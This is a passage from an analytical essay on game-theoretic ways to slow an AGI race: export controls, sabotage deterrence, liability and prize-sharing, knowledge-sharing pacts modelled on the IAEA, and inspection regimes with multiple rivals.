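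OpenAI's commitment has since become doubtful. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the company's restructuring, listed the promise among the safeguards that a new corporate structure could remove by default. In April 2026 the company published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but does not promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reads this as the end of the offer to step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that August, and the new principles don't expressly withdraw it.

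Altman now prefers to address the fear of a hostile winner by having no single winner. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and says the solution is to share the technology widely so that "no one" has the ring. If this worked, it would reduce the harm A expected from any one rival's success. It would do less to reduce the danger from recklessness, because more people could then cause a disaster.

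### Making the rival less likely to get there

A government can also try to slow D down, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips. If D then had only a 20 per cent chance of deploying while A waited, A could reasonably wait even if D was as reckless and hostile as before.

For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its rivals. A leader that eases off while tightening export controls, as Amodei proposes, has given up only the first.

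The controls might convince D that A is seeking permanent dominance. With the figures above, D would rather leave the race to A unless it expects to lose more than about 316 if A succeeds safely. Fear of permanent dominance could push D's expected loss above that level. D would then have fewer chips but a stronger reason to deploy whatever it had.

Sabotage is a more drastic way to stop a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Each major power knows that the others could disable any AI project that threatened them, for instance with a cyberattack, so none tries to dominate the rest. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

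Sabotage would happen before the winner's system was ready, so it avoids Hunter Ash's objection that a country beaten to AGI may have nothing left to retaliate with. Suppose D had a 60 per cent chance of trying to deploy while A waited, and A could stop two out of three attempts. D's chance of succeeding would then be 20 per cent, low enough for A to wait.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the steps by which sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. Its precedents include the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It argues that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

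Both conditions could fail near the end of a race. A country that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites or protect it better. Its rival might then attack early, while it still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it does not recommend attacking anyone and argues that states can prevent escalation if they maintain the arrangement carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing, but warn that deterrence by sabotage could become unstable.

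The threat of sabotage would restrain A as well. D has no reason to trust A's estimate of how safe its own project is, so D might sabotage a careful project as readily as a careless one. That would suit a leader that wanted everyone to stop, but not one that was slowing down to finish safely.

### Making it less profitable to go first

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs that drive the race. A regulator could impose an extra loss on a player that deploys an unsafe system, or the winner could share the prize.

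When both players have a safety level of 0.8, the aim is to raise the prize at which they start racing from 12.5 to 512.5, the point at which deploying benefits them as a pair. If the leader also had to pay a liability, K, when its system proved unsafe, and the follower got a share, S, of the prize when it proved safe, the minimum prize worth racing for would be

(I + (1 − s)K) / (s(1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deploying and s is the safety level. The table gives the result for several combinations.

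| Liability | Follower's share | Minimum prize worth racing for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 262.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 512.5 |
| 0 | 10% | 15.6 |
| 0 | 40% | 62.5 |
| 0 | about 49% | 512.5 |
| 360 | 40% | 512.5 |

The leader eases off only if the liability reaches 2,000, twice what a disaster would cost each player, because the leader then has to take into account its rival's loss as well as its own. Sharing the prize has little effect until the split is almost equal. The remedies work much better together. If the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize, a liability of 360 is enough.

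Neither is easy to enforce. Twice the cost of a global disaster is more than any company or government could pay, and after the worst kind of disaster nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers put up money before they deploy, either in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined event occurs. A developer that deployed without a safety certificate from an independent body would forfeit the money, even if nothing went wrong.

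That would make the sum smaller than the one Tan's formula gives. Under the formula, the developer pays the liability only when the system is unsafe, which happens one time in five here. A certain loss of 400 would deter a developer as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 2,000. Tan also notes that smaller liabilities would still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive.

But some authority must be able to take the money from both sides. The United States could impose this liability on American companies but not on the Chinese government, and a liability that bound only A would not stop D. A player that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to forfeit the money.

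Sharing the prize is hard to guarantee because the winner pays only after it has won. Tan relies on a *windfall clause*, an advance commitment to distribute the profits from AGI, and assumes states could agree to one by treaty. But if AGI makes the winner as powerful as Tan assumes, the loser could not enforce the treaty. Money may also be poor compensation for a state that expects to lose its independence.

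Sharing the prize also does not remove the saviour premium. Suppose A again thinks its safety level is 0.8 and D's is 0.6, and the prize is 100. Even if the follower got the whole prize, leading would be worth −210 to A and following −340. A would still go first to avoid the greater risk of disaster it sees if D leads.

A large enough liability can outweigh the premium. For a prize of 100, any liability above 350 would deter two players that were equally safe and knew it, but deterring A would take more than 1,350. The liability would at least weigh more heavily on D, the reckless side, because D would be twice as likely as A to have to pay.

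### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead give a laggard something it wants in exchange for staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

In their model, two states do research over many periods, and nobody knows when the next discovery will come. Discoveries bring benefits along the way, but some turn out to harm both states when one state first uses them. The first state to reach a major milestone, which they call transformative AI, gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss. Sharing discoveries keeps the states from duplicating each other's research. It also lets the laggard avoid repeating the leader's mistakes by using technology the leader has already tested.

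No outside authority enforces the pact. Each state keeps to it because it expects the race to resume otherwise. Suppose that winning instead of losing is worth 100 to each side, the shared knowledge is worth 30 to the laggard, and sharing leaves the leader 5 worse off. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, so it accepts only if that chance is below 30 per cent. The leader avoids an equal chance of losing, so it keeps sharing only if the laggard's chance is above 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and each side chooses only once in this example, while the model covers many periods.

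Stafford and Trager find the same pattern when the rewards for being first are high. A laggard that is very close would rather race than make a deal, and a leader that is far ahead doesn't need one. Mutual fear narrows the range in between, where a deal is possible. If fear made winning instead of losing worth 300 to each side, a deal would require the laggard's chance of winning to be between about 2 and 10 per cent.

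Cash doesn't work as well as shared knowledge for getting a laggard to stop racing. A laggard that takes regular payments and stops its research falls further behind each year. Once it is too far behind to win, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that sees this coming will reject the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The laggard needs its threat to race to stay believable, just as a seller who charges buyers for keeping an object off the market needs a believable threat to sell it.

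The leader therefore has to accept that the rival it fears will remain a serious competitor. It also has to find knowledge that is valuable to that rival but of little use for the dangerous technology. This may be hard in AI if the same methods improve both everyday products and the most powerful systems.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA of the title, provides some of that help and advises on safety. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could increase vastly within a decade. About 40 countries have been able to build the weapons, but only nine have built them.

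The treaty was not the only reason countries went without nuclear weapons. An ally's nuclear weapons protected many of them, and some critics think civilian nuclear help has spread knowledge that is useful for weapons. Stafford and Trager still think the help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without a bomb, although Ukraine had several other reasons for giving up its weapons.

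Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive even if the leader can't be sure the laggard is holding back, or the laggard can't be sure the leader is sharing everything. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, so hiding it means losing revenue. But that won't do much to deter a leader that cares more about reaching transformative AI than about this year's sales. In practice, they suggest, the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or reveal particular milestones on a schedule.

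### What would each side have to see?

If A and D agree to slow down together, A needs to know how quickly D could deploy if it broke the agreement. Inspectors need to discover cheating early enough for A to respond, but they don't need to know D's intentions. If D would need three months to finish a system and inspectors would take two months to notice, A would have one month to respond.

Inspections can be useful even if they sometimes miss cheating. Suppose that when inspectors catch D cheating, A has time to deploy first at its present safety level of 0.8. If A thinks D is 50 per cent likely to cheat, A can wait as long as inspectors have at least a 39 per cent chance of catching any cheating. If A thinks D is 80 per cent likely to cheat, inspectors need at least an 85 per cent chance of catching it.

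Tan suggests monitoring built into computing hardware, mandatory independent audits and a requirement that developers be able to explain how their systems work. A liability scheme would need the same checks, because someone must be able to certify that a system is safe.

D needs different evidence. As the laggard, it has to know that A is not using the slowdown to extend its lead, and it may also want to know what A will do with a finished system. Inspectors can check how much computing power A is using, but not how A will behave after it wins. Tan would combine verification with a share of the prize for the loser, to keep D from rushing out an unsafe system when it sees that A is about to succeed.

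Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before going past agreed levels of capability. At the first level, developers would have to show they could reliably monitor what a model does, because OpenAI has found this harder as its models have become more capable. Common rules would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals.

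OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a level. The company has published its own progress on this measure, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

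Outside evaluators with the access Amodei has proposed could check some of these figures. But a perplexity score describes only the model someone chose to test, not whether a rival has a better one in training or how soon it could be ready. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### When there are several rivals to fear

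A leader that is reassured about one rival may still be afraid to slow down. If each of three rivals has a 15 per cent chance of deploying while A waits, and their decisions are independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one does. If all three are as reckless as D, this risk is just enough to make A go first, although it would wait if it faced only one of them.

Tan notes that the loss from a shared disaster still cancels out with more than two players. The remedies also have to be larger. With a third player that would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, the liability has to rise from 2,000 to 3,000 to make the leader allow for everyone's losses. If the leader shared the prize instead, it would have to give away about 66 per cent, up from 49 per cent with one rival.

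Pacts become harder too. A leader that shares knowledge with D can't be sure D won't pass it to another rival that has promised nothing. Two laggards may be at different distances from the leader, so that one is willing to make a deal and the other would rather race. And if several developers fear D, each would like another to pay for the inspections or give D the help it wants, like the bidders who each left it to the others to block a feared buyer.

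A leader could ease off without stopping every rival if the only developer likely to overtake it was one whose success it could accept. Similarly, firm A would pay far less to keep the patent from B than from D. The leader would need agreements or controls only for the rivals it feared, though these may be the ones least willing to let inspectors in.
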